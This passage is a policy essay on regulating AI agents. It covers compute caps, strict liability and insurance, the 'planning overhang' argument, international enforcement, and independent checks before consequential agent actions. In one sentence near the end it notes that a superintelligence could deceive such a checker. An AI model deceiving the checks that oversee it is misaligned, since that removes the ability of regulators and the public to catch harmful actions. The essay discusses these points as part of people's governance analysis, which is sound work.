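If agents sell better and owners can't easily hold back alone, governments might have to change the incentives. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, set out a plan for this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He worries most about systems that combine high intelligence, wide generality and a high degree of autonomy. He wants governments to prevent companies from building systems that have all three at or above human level, and he wants developers to build powerful tools that people can control. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins, for example, may be far better than any scientist at its task without being general or autonomous.

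Aguirre's plan relies partly on regulating computing power, which is easier to measure than autonomy. Companies would have to report how much they use, and laws would cap the amount used to train and run a system. Developers of systems that combine the three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm they caused even without proof of negligence. Safety requirements would become stricter as systems became more capable and dangerous.

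Regulators would have to revise a cap on computing power often. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so under a fixed cap, developers could get ten times as much out of the permitted computing power after about two years. Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but each reduction would restrict more computers and companies.

Liability has a different weakness, which is that a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company earns an extra \$100 million a year by selling an agent instead of an oracle, and the agent adds a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that costs \$50 billion. The expected harm is \$500 million a year, so society would be better off with the oracle. But if the company has only \$5 billion to lose, its own expected loss is \$50 million a year, and selling the agent is still profitable. Compulsory insurance could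 reduce this problem if insurers could estimate the risk and afford to pay. Neither liability nor insurance would help if the disaster left no one to sue or be sued.

*LLMs as a planning overhang* raises a more basic objection to restricting agents while promoting tools. People will probably build agents anyway, and if planning tools have improved a lot by then, agents connected to them would become powerful very suddenly. The post suggests that it might be safer to speed up research on agents and slow down work on planning tools. Part of this argument is out of date, because companies now develop agents and the models behind them together. But the danger would return if a ban stopped companies from selling agents while the underlying models kept improving. Anyone willing to break the ban could then turn a model into an agent in an afternoon by running it in a loop. This is a reason for the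 law to limit models' capabilities as well as their uses, as Aguirre proposes.

International competition makes any such law harder to keep. A country that allowed only oracles would give up the work that agents do, and it couldn't easily tell whether a rival's data centre was running oracles or agents. Large training runs are easier to detect, so an agreement to limit computing power might be easier to enforce than one to ban agents. It would still need inspections, which the leading countries have little experience of accepting for AI.

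A more modest law could allow agents but require an independent check before any action that could seriously affect other people. *AI Safety* proposes common formats for recording what agents did, which checks intervened and what happened, so that countries could compare guardrails and learn from one another's failures. Such a law would not stop a superintelligence that could deceive the checker, and someone would have to decide which actions were serious enough to cover. But it would give companies a reason to pay for guardrails that protect strangers. Regulators also wouldn't have to define an agent, because the same rule could apply to any software that acts on other people's affairs, for example by cancelling their bookings.
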